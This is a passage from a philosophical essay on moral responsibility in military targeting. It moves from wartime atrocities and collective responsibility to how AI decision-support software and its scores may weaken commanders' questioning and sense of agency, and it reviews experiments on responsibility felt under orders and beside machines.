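These rules have little effect unless somebody asks soldiers for their reasons. The worst case that Schieman discusses shows what can happen when superiors don't. Private Steven Green and three other US soldiers left their post in Iraq and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister.

The army had enlisted Green on a waiver despite his criminal record. Before the murders he told fellow soldiers, a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a combat-stress screening form he wrote that he had no interests other than killing Iraqis. Several of these people could have asked what he meant, and at least his commander could have taken him off duty, but Green went on serving with a weapon.

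Another private, Justin Watt, exposed the crime. He was twenty-two and had only second-hand accounts, which he pieced together and reported while serving in remote places alongside the murderers, who were armed. His battalion commander was so annoyed by the gaps in the report that he talked of charging Watt with making false statements. Watt exposed what the formal chain of command had failed to expose, but he had to risk his life to do it. We can't tell from a single case how many soldiers in his position say nothing.

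Legal advisers are supposed to make such courage less necessary. Additional Protocol I requires states to have them available to commanders. An adviser normally can't veto a strike, but having to explain it to a lawyer may help a commander notice that her evidence is weak.

Units can avoid that conversation. Marguiles (2023) reports in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that certain US targeting units relied too heavily on claims of self-defense against an imminent threat. This let them bypass the rules of engagement and the procedures for deliberate targeting, which senior commanders and civilian officials had imposed to limit civilian harm. Marguiles also cites the RAND Corporation's judgment that training in avoiding civilian harm was "negligible" in many parts of the US military.

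Investigators can still question soldiers after the event. When a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel but found no war crime, reasoning that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. *Mistakes in War* (2024) identifies several weaknesses in US investigations, including inadequate video footage, incomplete or inaccurate strike logs, a failure to account for credible new information, and a reliance on units to investigate themselves. Colleagues who examine their own strike do answer to one another, but they also share an interest in a mild verdict, so it matters that some investigators come from outside the unit.

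### The cog defence

Defendants in the postwar trials often said that they had been cogs in a machine, and that somebody else would have done the job if they hadn't. Arendt, who called bureaucracy "the rule of nobody", thought this was a correct description of how bureaucracy works. A bureaucracy depends on being able to replace anyone, and a political scientist explaining how it works has to describe people as cogs.

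A court, however, tries a person. If he blames the system, the judges will ask why he became a cog in it or remained one. To shift the responsibility, he has to name other people, who then become possible defendants too. The system can count as a mitigating circumstance, as poverty can in an ordinary criminal case, but not as an excuse.

Asking why someone remained a cog assumes that he had a choice, and Arendt thought he nearly always did. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) discusses her claim that there is "no such thing as obedience in political and moral matters". On her view, adults who say they obeyed a government actually supported it, and should be asked why. She argued that even a threat to a person's life, which may legally excuse a crime, does not morally justify it.

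This is a convincing reply to Eichmann, who knew where the trains were going, but a less convincing one to someone who contributed a small part to a killing without knowing what the other parts were.

### Many hands and collateral damage

Such cases raise the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. He wanted to trace what each public official had contributed and could have known, and he rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole.

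Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, describe a drone strike as a collective action by people in a complex hierarchy, many of whom know only what their own role requires. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, and a Pentagon investigation called it an "honest mistake". Everyone involved may have been honestly mistaken, but Talbert and Wolfendale argue that investigators overlook responsibility if they ask only what each individual knew and intended.

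Neta Crawford (2013), in *Accountability for Killing*, looks at the organisation instead. She distinguishes three kinds of collateral damage, the military term for incidental harm to civilians:

- In a genuine accident, nobody wanted the harm and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.
- Systemic collateral damage happens when an organisation's practices and beliefs make accidents recur predictably. Nobody foresees the particular deaths, but anyone could foresee that there will be some.
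- In foreseen killing, planners expect civilians to die and judge the military advantage to be worth it.

Crawford thinks armies present many systemic deaths as accidents. Her best evidence is that civilian deaths rose and fell when the United States changed its rules of engagement or procedures, which would be surprising if the deaths were just bad luck.

Crawford also points out that a soldier who deliberately kills a few civilians may go to prison for life, while an operation that incidentally kills dozens or hundreds may lead to no punishment. She argues that it is a mistake to hold individuals responsible for systemic deaths when the organisation's training, weapons, doctrine and tactics create the conditions for them. International criminal law does little to correct this. Talbert and Wolfendale cite the legal scholar Adil Haque, who points out that under the Rome Statute, the treaty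 of the International Criminal Court, even an unreasonable mistake about whether people are civilians rules out the intent needed to convict. The court would therefore have to acquit a soldier who never considered whether civilians were there.

Crawford treats the military as an "imperfect moral agent" that is responsible alongside its members. This is collective responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes as belonging to a group and not to separate individuals. Saba Bazargan, in a 2015 review of *Accountability for Killing*, objects that this gives victims only an abstraction to blame, and that Crawford declines to say whether or how anyone could punish the military. Bazargan also thinks treating the military as an agent is unnecessary, because policymakers, commanders and soldiers can each be responsible to a different degree,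 depending on what they contributed, how important their role was and how free they were to act otherwise.

Crawford's evidence seems to support Bazargan here. If fewer civilians died after someone tightened the rules, then the identifiable people who could have tightened them earlier had some control over the deaths. Talbert and Wolfendale suggest that planners should show at least as much concern for foreign civilians as they would think appropriate if an enemy's operations were endangering civilians at home. Planners who knowingly fall short deserve blame even if they never intended a particular death.

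### Can people share responsibility without losing it?

Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, explains how several people can be responsible for one killing without any need for a collective agent. In his example, a soldier reports that a man is digging and seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study close-up video from a drone and correctly conclude that he is. The commander then gives the order, and the operator fires.

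Miller calls this a joint action. The participants share an end, which is to kill the man if and only if they know he is laying a bomb. Each intentionally does her own part, correctly believing that the parts together will achieve that end, and each has the end only because the others do. The operator would not fire without the analysts' finding, and the analysts would not pass it on unless they expected someone to act on it. Each is therefore individually responsible for her own part and jointly responsible with the others for the man's death.

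An army also has to decide who is officially responsible for the strike. It may hold only the commander responsible, but Miller sees a case for making analysts, operators and commanders jointly answerable for very bad outcomes they could have avoided. Commanders would face heavier punishment than their subordinates, and people who failed to report a wrong might be liable too. Miller thinks armies could also close responsibility gaps by redesigning jobs to create new responsibilities. For example, if analysts have an explicit duty to reach findings independent of what their commander hopes to hear, there is somebody to question when a finding is wrong.

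Schieman reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of war. Soldiers do not kill strictly for their own purposes. A political community directs them to violence, and commanders shape how they carry it out, so blame for a wrongful killing rarely falls on one person. He argues that the leaders in the Green case would have been to blame for ignoring the danger even if Green had killed no one, and that their guilt does not lessen his.

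Arendt's remark about the Germans who declared their collective guilt after the war, "Where all are guilty, no one is", does not refute either of them. Responsibility does not shrink when people divide it. If two people plan a murder and carry it out together, neither is only half guilty. In a policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), Miller adds that joint responsibility comes on top of each participant's individual responsibility for her own role. Arendt was criticising innocent people who claimed guilt and thereby hid those who had done something. Miller's account covers only people who contributed or who failed to act when they should have, and an inquiry can list them.

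The objection is harder to answer if it is about how people feel. Someone may be fully responsible along with twenty others and still feel untroubled because the others are responsible too. Schieman's argument is about who deserves blame, so it can't settle how people feel, and experiments on people acting under orders are better evidence. Miller's proposal may help a little, because an analyst with a duty of her own knows what people will ask her, while someone only vaguely aware that everyone is responsible has no particular question to prepare for.

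Miller's account also has trouble with very long chains. The members of his drone crew all know what they are doing together, but an analyst who flagged a telephone number months earlier may have had no strike in mind, and it is doubtful that she shares an end with the operator who fires. Filler worries that when an organisation splits a lethal decision into many small steps, each participant can regard herself as only a technical contributor.

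### Where software enters the chain

Some weapons have long selected their own targets. The US Navy's Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s, launched a torpedo when it detected what seemed to be the sound of a Soviet submarine. Schieman treats the officers who decided where and when to lay it as responsible for the result. Captor did one narrow job at the end of the chain. Newer software also does work that soldiers further up used to do for one another:

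- **Intelligence analysts.** Software searches surveillance data and proposes targets. In the arrangement that Miller recommends, an analyst then verifies each one, for instance by studying additional close-up imagery.
- **Planners.** According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, AI can quickly generate and evaluate multiple scenarios for the army's planning process.
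- **Targeting staff.** The same article describes US Army trials in which a system called FIRESTORM cut targeting and coordination from minutes to seconds. Filler reports that advanced targeting systems also streamline the assessment of likely civilian harm and the checks that precede a strike.
- **Advisers on the enemy's intentions.** Filler fears that a commander who receives a confident prediction of attack from a decision-support system may feel that she has no choice but to strike first.
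- **Artillery crews.** Australian gunners use firing data that a computer has calculated. Before they fire, someone must independently check the data by hand against maps and safety traces.

Software has also created at least one new job, the "AI officer", who supervised the algorithms' decisions in trials by Australia, Britain and the United States. The artillery check reflects an older idea, requiring a soldier who did not produce the figures to vouch for them before anyone fires.

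## What changes when the adviser is a machine?

In an invented case, a commander has to decide whether to bomb a warehouse at the edge of a town. Drone footage shows men loading crates onto a lorry at night. Her intelligence analyst thinks the building is an ammunition store, and she asks him why. He says he recognised one of the men from a rocket-launching site. She asks what he would expect to see if the place stored flour. He admits that the footage would look much the same, and that he hasn't checked whether the town's bakeries load at night. The legal adviser asks who sleeps in the house next door. Nobody knows, so the commander postpones the strike and sends the drone back.

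Now suppose software takes the analyst's place. It combines the footage with telephone data and records of past strikes. The commander's screen shows the warehouse with a score of 0.87, third on a list of forty targets, and she can click to see which data raised the score most. The legal adviser still asks about the house next door, and the software estimates that it is empty.

It isn't obvious which team will decide better. The analyst might have been exhausted or told the commander what she wanted to hear. The software may have processed months of footage that he never had time to watch. In both versions, the commander has the same authority and her superiors would ask her for an explanation, but the conversation before and after the decision differs.

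### What the commander loses, keeps and gains

MacIntyre held that a moral agent needs other people to acknowledge her as more than the holder of a role. The analyst has served with the commander for a year and knows that rockets killed two of her soldiers last week, so he can ask whether she would be in such a hurry if they were still alive. No targeting procedure includes that question. The software that replaces him has no data about her grief, and most officers would probably object to the surveillance needed to collect it. The commander also loses a colleague whose honesty and courage she had to judge, as he judged hers.

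She still has the legal adviser, her deputy and her friends, any of whom could ask the same thing. A direct gain is hard to find, but there could be an indirect one. If the software saves her staff four hours of watching footage, they could spend one of those hours talking. Whether they do depends on the army, and armies value such systems mostly for speeding up targeting.

MacIntyre's next precondition is justified confidence in one's own judgment, which comes from having others criticise it. Here the losses and gains from machine advice are more evenly matched. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz compares a strike recommendation from a machine with one from a human commander. An operator usually knows something about the commander's training, preferences and biases. If an order puts people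 with darker skin at a disadvantage, he may know enough to see that he should challenge it, but he may have no way to notice the same bias when it comes from a system's training data.

The commander in the invented case has similar knowledge of her analyst. She may have learned that he becomes overcautious after a mistake, and she can allow for that. She could get to know software too, but Schwarz points out that these systems need frequent updates, which make it hard for users to form a reliable picture of how they behave. The legal adviser's agreement also gives her less reason for confidence, because he used to hear the analyst's doubts at first hand and now looks at the same score she does.

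But software has no career to protect, so its score won't drift towards what the commander hopes to see unless its designers or its training data cause that. Its makers can also test it on a thousand past cases and tell her how often a score of 0.87 turned out to be right. Few human analysts have such a record. This record is a good reason to trust the score but a weaker reason for her to trust her own judgment, since she also has to judge whether the warehouse is worth the risk to the people next door.

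The last precondition is accountability as a person, including to those one has deliberated with. The analyst had to stand by his report, and he knew the commander might ask him about it the next morning. She was also accountable to him. If she had bombed the warehouse over his objections, he could have asked her why, and she would have had to give a reason or look evasive. She can overrule the software without having to explain herself to it.

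The commander must still account for the strike to her superiors, and arguably to any survivors. The software may help with this, because it can record exactly what was on her screen when she approved the strike, and incomplete strike logs have weakened US investigations. But the record helps only if somebody reads it and questions her about it.

Replacing one analyst with software would probably have little effect on an officer who has argued with analysts for twenty years, because she already asks herself most of their questions. The change matters more if software replaces most of the people she would have argued with, or if her successor never works with an analyst.

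### How calculation could crowd out judgment

The worry that machines weaken people's sense of responsibility is older than artificial intelligence. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who pioneered cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), feared organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". In 1960 he added that being able to stop a machine is not enough, because people may lack the information to know that they should.

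The philosopher Günther Anders raised a related fear in letters to Claude Eatherly, a former US pilot who had played a small, indirect part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders thought that people could now serve, "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they could not imagine and would not approve of if they could. Yet Eatherly felt immense guilt over his part. He may have been an exception, but his case shows that playing a small part in such a system does not always deaden a person's sense of responsibility.

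In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz quote both men and develop the worry into a detailed argument. They write about autonomous weapons, but Schwarz applies much of the same reasoning to systems whose recommendations a person must approve. The warehouse shows how the process might work.

Designers choose the data before anyone looks at the warehouse, and that choice fixes which considerations can count. Schwarz argues that whatever people cannot easily turn into data drops out of the calculation. Software classifies chairs and cats well, but it has more trouble with friendship, enmity and culture. It may also rely on an irrelevant feature. In one experiment, a program learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the photographs. The researchers had chosen the photographs to produce this flaw, but it can also happen by accident. The warehouse's score might mostly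 reflect lorries loading at night, which happens at bakeries as well as ammunition stores.

The software then expresses its result as a number. Renic and Schwarz stress that this number is always an approximation, and they fear what happens when an organisation starts to manage killing by numbers. In Vietnam, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the US military measured its progress by counting enemy dead. This pressured troops to produce bodies, and many of them treated anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothing as a potential enemy. One American medic called the result "a real incentivizing of death". A ranked list of targets could have a similar but milder effect. Somebody will ask how many targets are left once a screen shows forty of them, though nobody would have asked the analyst that.

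Agreeing also becomes easier than disagreeing. The commander can accept the target with a click, but to refuse it she needs a reason she could still defend if the warehouse turns out to have been full of rockets. Schwarz adds a psychological explanation. When people use computers, they tend to reason quickly and automatically, as they do in routine matters, and so play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. Schwarz also cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's observation that people credit opaque machines with intentions, and come to treat the machine as the expert and themselves as novices.

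Renic and Schwarz connect this with the psychologist Herbert Kelman's explanation of how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation lets people leave the moral judgment to someone in authority. Routinisation divides the work into small tasks, so that moral questions rarely come up. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem not to matter morally. Renic and Schwarz argue that software can authorise a killing without any order from a superior, because it seems neutral and better informed than the people using it. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) cites a press report on Project Maven that said a person could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, which would leave 45 seconds for each.

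Finally, nobody can usefully reproach the software. If the warehouse turned out to have held flour, the commander could be angry with the analyst. The analyst could apologise, defend himself, or point out that she had rushed him. On McGeer's account, both of them would learn to do better through exchanges like this. Engineers can retrain the software after a mistake, but that doesn't improve the commander's questions.

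Each of these steps is plausible, but the history doesn't show how much artificial intelligence adds to them. McNamara's officers had no software that selected targets. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the US drone programme, where Barack Obama later said "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". People operated those drones, and analysts sometimes referred to the person they were following as a "selector" rather than by name. Renic and Schwarz accept that systematic killing is older than autonomous weapons, and deny any moral equivalence between these weapons and the genocides they discuss. Their cases show that people can kill callously when an organisation classifies the targets and divides up the work. Software could make both the classifying and the dividing easier, but an army can slow the process down, for instance by hiding the score until the commander has written down her own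 view.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) turns to proposed remedies and criticizes work on "responsible AI" for concentrating on whether systems comply with the law. Since lawful acts can still be unethical, she thinks the label may weaken ethical thinking. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. In her view, being responsible means answering to people who address you, and requires treating everyone affected by a use of force as a human being, not as a data point.

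Schwarz's point doesn't depend on etymology, which proves little about ethics. A commander might satisfy every item on a responsible-AI checklist without answering to anyone in the town. The same could have been true when her analyst was human. He didn't represent the townspeople, although he could at least imagine being one of them.

### Questioning and blaming a machine

The commander can question the software in a limited sense. If she asks why the warehouse scored 0.87, it can list the data that contributed most. That list explains the score, but it doesn't justify the strike. A justification would have to appeal to something outside the system, such as the law or the value of the lives next door, and a person would have to be willing to defend it.

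Blaming the software makes even less sense if, as Strawson thought, resentment is a response to ill will or indifference. Present software doesn't care about anyone's interests, so it can't be callous about them. The commander may still get angry with it, as people do with a car that won't start, but it isn't a proper target for anger. The objective attitude suits software better, since people can test, repair, restrict or withdraw it. Dealing with a machine also involves none of the strain that Strawson thought people sometimes want to escape, so an officer might come to prefer it to colleagues.

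Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that people could hold artificially intelligent systems responsible in some ways. He looks for mechanisms, such as sanctions, that work on very different kinds of things, and admits that the result falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to people. He notes that courts fine corporations, although a corporation is unlikely to respond as we want a wrongdoer to. But a fine takes money from people who can then change how the firm behaves. Retraining the commander's software would not affect anyone in this way unless the developer had to pay for it.

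One could go further than Tigard and divide responsibility according to ability. When an adult and a child act together, we hold the adult more responsible because she can foresee more and intervene in more ways. If software foresees more than the commander, it would seem to deserve the larger share. But assigning it that share would have little practical effect. The software can't suffer punishment or make amends, and the most its owner could do is insure it so that victims receive some money. This reasoning also suits machines that act, such as a car that brakes by itself, better than software that only advises. In the warehouse case, the commander makes the final decision, and a theory that gave part of her responsibility to the software would mainly benefit her.

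*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) starts from the needs of the people a decision affects. On this view, a decision loses moral legitimacy if it leaves no recognisable human who can explain the harm, apologise for it or repair it, even if the decision reduces harm overall. One of Parks's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her about six seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The car's design left emergency braking to the safety driver, who was not paying enough attention to notice that a person was in danger.

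Parks compares good uses of AI to a prosthesis, which restores a person's abilities without taking over her life. By this standard, software that drew the commander's attention to a light in the house next door would be a good use of AI, but a score that led people to stop discussing the house would not.

### Could a language model argue back?

The software in the example produces only a score. A language model could do more of what the analyst did. It could generate questions, such as what a flour store would look like, list the weak points in the evidence and draft the case against the strike. It would be available at any hour, and a nervous lieutenant could use it to rehearse an objection before facing a colonel. A good criticism can improve the commander's judgment whatever its source. If she reads in a model's output that bakeries load at night, she gains a reason for doubt even though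 the model has nothing at stake.

When a commander decides how seriously to take an objection, it matters whether the adviser risks anything by making it. An analyst who contradicts his commander risks annoying her, so she has some reason to think he means it. A model instructed to object to every strike takes no such risk, and she may soon treat its objections as a formality. Such a model could easily become another of MacIntyre's officially approved protesters. The commander can also end the exchange with a model whenever she likes, or rephrase her question until she gets the answer she wants.

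McGeer and Pettit thought that people notice more moral reasons when they care what an audience will think of them. People readily credit machines with intentions, so some officers may come to care what a model thinks of them. They would be trying to earn the respect of something that probably can't respect anyone. This might make them more careful for a while, but the habit could easily break down because it depends on a mistake they could discover at any time.

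A model also lacks the standing, in Darwall's sense, to demand an answer. It can produce the sentence "Why did you approve this?", but the commander owes it no reply. She does owe one to her superiors and her staff, and the model could help them by preparing questions for them to ask her in person. The legal adviser would have to avoid assuming that the model had thought of everything. If he stopped raising his own objections, the team would have replaced a critic it has to answer with one it can ignore.

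### Is the old practice worth protecting?

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, thinks that philosophers who worry about AI and responsibility are protecting the wrong thing. In Gogoshin's view, praise and blame have two main purposes, both of which serve cooperation: to encourage people to behave responsibly, which reduces harm, and to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. Gogoshin argues that AI threatens neither purpose, and that blame often serves them badly anyway.

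People who fear blame may learn to avoid it instead of learning to care about the reasons behind it, and they may hide their mistakes. Gogoshin cites the philosopher Bruce Waller's example of Toyota, which once fired workers for errors on the assembly line, so workers concealed small problems until they became large ones. Toyota later began to treat finding a problem as a contribution and to look for the underlying causes, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Waller gives a similar example from air traffic control, where errors fell sharply after managers stopped treating them as individual negligence.

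Gogoshin also answers the complaint that machines are opaque and hard to control, arguing that human minds are opaque too and that people are good at inventing reasons for what they have already done. Developers can estimate how often a system fails, and machines don't act out of selfishness or righteous anger. Gogoshin worries more about people who deploy systems too early or give them too much authority. The remedy is control at the outset. Everyone with a legitimate stake should know what a system does and how often it goes wrong, and should consent to its use.

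In the warehouse case, then, the analyst's fear of reproach was not what made the arrangement valuable. If he had been more afraid, he might have kept quiet about the bakeries. This is a serious objection to the view that the main problem with machines is that we can't blame them.

A defender of MacIntyre can accept most of this argument, however. Toyota's workers stopped fearing for their jobs, but they had to tell each other more about what had gone wrong. The example counts against punishing people for errors, but not against asking them to explain what happened. We also can't tell from it how much ending blame achieved by itself, because Toyota changed several things at once.

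Gogoshin's remedy is also poorly suited to war. The family in the house next to the warehouse has as great a stake as anyone, but no army will ask for its consent. In a factory, managers can treat a defect as an opportunity for improvement, and the customer can return the car, but the survivors of a mistaken strike can reasonably want more than a promise that the next version will be better.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further, arguing that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome and that autonomous machines have the advantage of letting people embrace some of them. A commander with two terrible options might be better off if a machine chose. Schwarz, by contrast, thinks killing should always trouble those who do it. Much depends on whether that distress makes commanders more reluctant to strike, which would protect people in the town. If it only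 gives them nightmares afterwards, sparing them would be a kindness.

### Do critics idealise human soldiers?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with idealized soldiers. In a 2023 article quoted by Schwarz and Renic, he writes that in complying with the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He lists biases that distort people's decisions in combat, including overconfidence, stereotyping and confirmation bias, and doubts that training can do much about them. He also argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because people determine what kinds of target they will attack. He objects that critics who reject these weapons on principle would have to support a ban even if the weapons reduced civilian deaths.

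Renic and Schwarz, who oppose Heller, supply some evidence for his view of people. They cite an analysis which found that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. Heller's complaint also applies to the invented case, because the analyst admits his doubts at once and the commander listens to him. In a real headquarters, the analyst might have been too tired to think of the bakeries, and the commander might not have asked.

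Schwarz and Renic reply that they never claimed soldiers were good. They argue that rage causes only some atrocities and that people calmly following a procedure commit others, which they think autonomous weapons are more likely to speed up than to prevent. They also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. For example, to show that weapons could learn to tell real guns from fake ones, he relied on a company's promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. They are right that this is poor evidence about war. But objections based on the faults of present systems will weaken as the systems improve, whereas the worry about people's relations with one another would remain even if the software made no mistakes.

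Heller still has a strong reply to that worry. If software halved the number of families killed by mistake, an army should use it even if its officers stopped learning from one another, because the families' lives matter more than the officers' understanding of themselves. To resist this argument, the pessimists have to show that the loss of questioning also causes deaths.

Targeting software could make strikes more accurate and still hit the wrong people more often, because it could increase the number of strikes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a headquarters used to carry out 100 strikes a month and 10 of them hit the wrong people. Software cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but it also makes strikes so easy that the headquarters now carries out 300 a month, and 15 of them hit the wrong people. This would happen only if commanders used faster targeting to attack more, and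 a full comparison would also have to count the lives that successful strikes save. Schwarz and Renic expect worse wars, but neither they nor the passages they quote from Heller provide such a count.

### An old dispute about responsibility

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon suspect that much of the disagreement over responsibility gaps isn't about machines. They examined seven authors who write about AI and found that the seven disagree on an old question, whether being responsible comes before being held responsible or, as Strawson thought, the other way round.

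Those who believe in a responsibility gap, such as Sparrow, base responsibility on capacities like control and autonomy, and conclude that nobody involved had enough of them. Some of their opponents base it on the same capacities but think that somebody involved had enough. Others base responsibility on social practices, which can adapt to new technology, so they see no gap either. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who both based responsibility on practices and believed in a gap. They conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

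The diagnosis rests on a small sample of seven authors, but it explains why the two sides so often talk past each other. Two philosophers could agree about everything that happened at the warehouse and still disagree about whether there was a responsibility gap, because they mean different things by "responsible".

The worry about the commander's working relationships is harder to treat as an old dispute, because it is a causal claim that people whom others seldom question will get worse at questioning themselves. Both theories are compatible with it. If responsibility depends on capacities, she might slowly lose one of them, and if it depends on practices, her headquarters might slowly abandon one. Choosing between the theories won't tell us whether either happens. Someone would have to study commanders before and after software replaced their analysts.

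## Do people feel and get held less responsible beside a machine?

Following commanders for years would be slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly run short experiments. In some, people do a task with a machine's help and rate how responsible they feel. In others, people read about someone who worked with a machine and judge how responsible that person is. The results seem to conflict. People often report feeling less responsible when software helps them, but they give a person more of the responsibility when that person's partner is an AI than when it is a colleague.

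### When the machine leaves one option

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos in which the drone got into trouble, for instance because of bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. The participant then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Some people could choose any of the six. For others, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. The AI never removed the right action, but the tenth flight had none, so the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

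People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six. They also saw a weaker link between their own conduct and the crash, and felt they had known less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

People offered only one action could still reject it, but they did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. An officer who sees a single recommended target often does have a good alternative, which is not to strike.

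Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgments about the AI and its developer did not change with the number of actions. Their detailed results support this for the developer, but they report a significant difference between one action and six for the AI.

Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, yet people who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible for it. This makes the main finding more worrying, because their feeling depended on the options they saw even though none of them could help. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". An army could give an approving officer two buttons instead of one, and he might feel responsible again without having any more power over the outcome. An easy compromise also seems unlikely, because restricting people's choices in the experiment improved their decisions only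 when it left them a single action.

### Soldiers who take a machine's advice

Advice leaves every option open, but Belgian cadets still reported feeling less responsible when they received it. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets play drone operators who watched a radar display. An enemy left alone would kill five allied soldiers. An attack would kill the enemy, but if allies were close by, it also had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of killing ten, twenty or thirty of them.

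Each cadet worked with three versions of the software. The simplest only marked the area around the enemy. Another added a scale showing the risk to allies. The most advanced recommended the choice with the lower expected losses. For example, an attack that exposed 20 allies to a 20 per cent risk of death would kill four of them on average, so the software recommended it over an option that would certainly kill five.

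After working with each version, the cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the simplest version, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendations. It fell to 72 even though the risk scale only supplied information. The fall from 72 to 59 was not statistically significant.

The cadets rated themselves a good deal less responsible with the recommendations than with the simplest version, but their decisions were almost the same. They picked the choice with the lowest expected losses 96 per cent of the time with the recommendations and 94 per cent with the simplest version.

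*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect in a later experiment. Thirty-six cadets and officers decided whether to attack when civilians, allies or infrastructure might be at risk. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without an AI's recommendation. On the same scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 on average without the AI and 69 with it. The shorter deadline lowered the average from 73 to 71, and lowered it somewhat more when the decision was morally difficult. These differences are small on a 200-point scale, and on average the participants still considered themselves largely responsible.

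In another experiment with cadets and officers, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. *Split-Second Decisions* reports that participants again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when time was short, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was bad. They also followed some of the bad advice, an example of automation bias. Perhaps mistakes remind people that the decision is theirs, in which case people using very reliable software would get few such reminders.

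None of these results shows that software makes soldiers feel less responsible than a human adviser would, because the researchers compared working with a machine only to working without one or with one that did less. Anyone who receives advice may feel the decision is a little less their own, and a persuasive intelligence analyst might have lowered the ratings just as much. The cadets also experienced the conditions one after another, which made it fairly easy to guess what the researchers expected.

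AI advice doesn't always affect decisions either. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. A commander who has only a score and some drone footage has less reason to be confident.

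### Acting under orders

People who rate their own responsibility may give the answer that makes them look good. The psychologist Emilie Caspar and colleagues therefore use an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, made their finger move. Researchers use this effect, called intentional binding, to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their consequences.

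Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent and a victim. Agents gave the victim painful electric shocks, sometimes by their own choice and sometimes on the commander's orders. Acting on orders lowered the agents' sense of agency, and giving orders lowered the commanders' sense of agency too, even though an order leaves both people responsible.

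The effect of orders on the sense of agency differs between civilians and some soldiers. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), participants could earn money by shocking another person, and again they sometimes chose freely and sometimes followed orders. Civilian students showed the usual pattern of a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely. By the same measure, junior cadets and privates felt no more agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Senior cadets showed the same pattern as the civilians.

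Caspar and colleagues conclude that working in a strict hierarchy lowers the sense of agency even when people can choose freely, and that officer training may restore it. The first conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because the researchers scored each estimate of the delay against that participant's own average. This scoring makes differences between a person's free and ordered actions clearer, but it removes most of the information about whether one group had a weaker sense of agency overall.

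Brain recordings give some independent support for a difference between ranks. The brain's response to the tone was stronger in senior cadets than in privates, whether or not they were acting on orders. Junior cadets and civilians did not differ on this measure.

Among the junior cadets, those who stayed in the army had a weaker sense of agency than those who later left. This counts against the explanation that the senior cadets had a strong sense of agency only because cadets with a weaker one had left. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the officers' results may reflect the accountability that comes with their role. This would fit McGeer's view that people become responsible by being treated as responsible. But the study can't confirm it, because each group had only about 30 or 40 people and the researchers compared different people at one time instead of following the same cadets through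 their training.

Refusing an order may not restore a person's sense of agency. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when disobeying helped someone.

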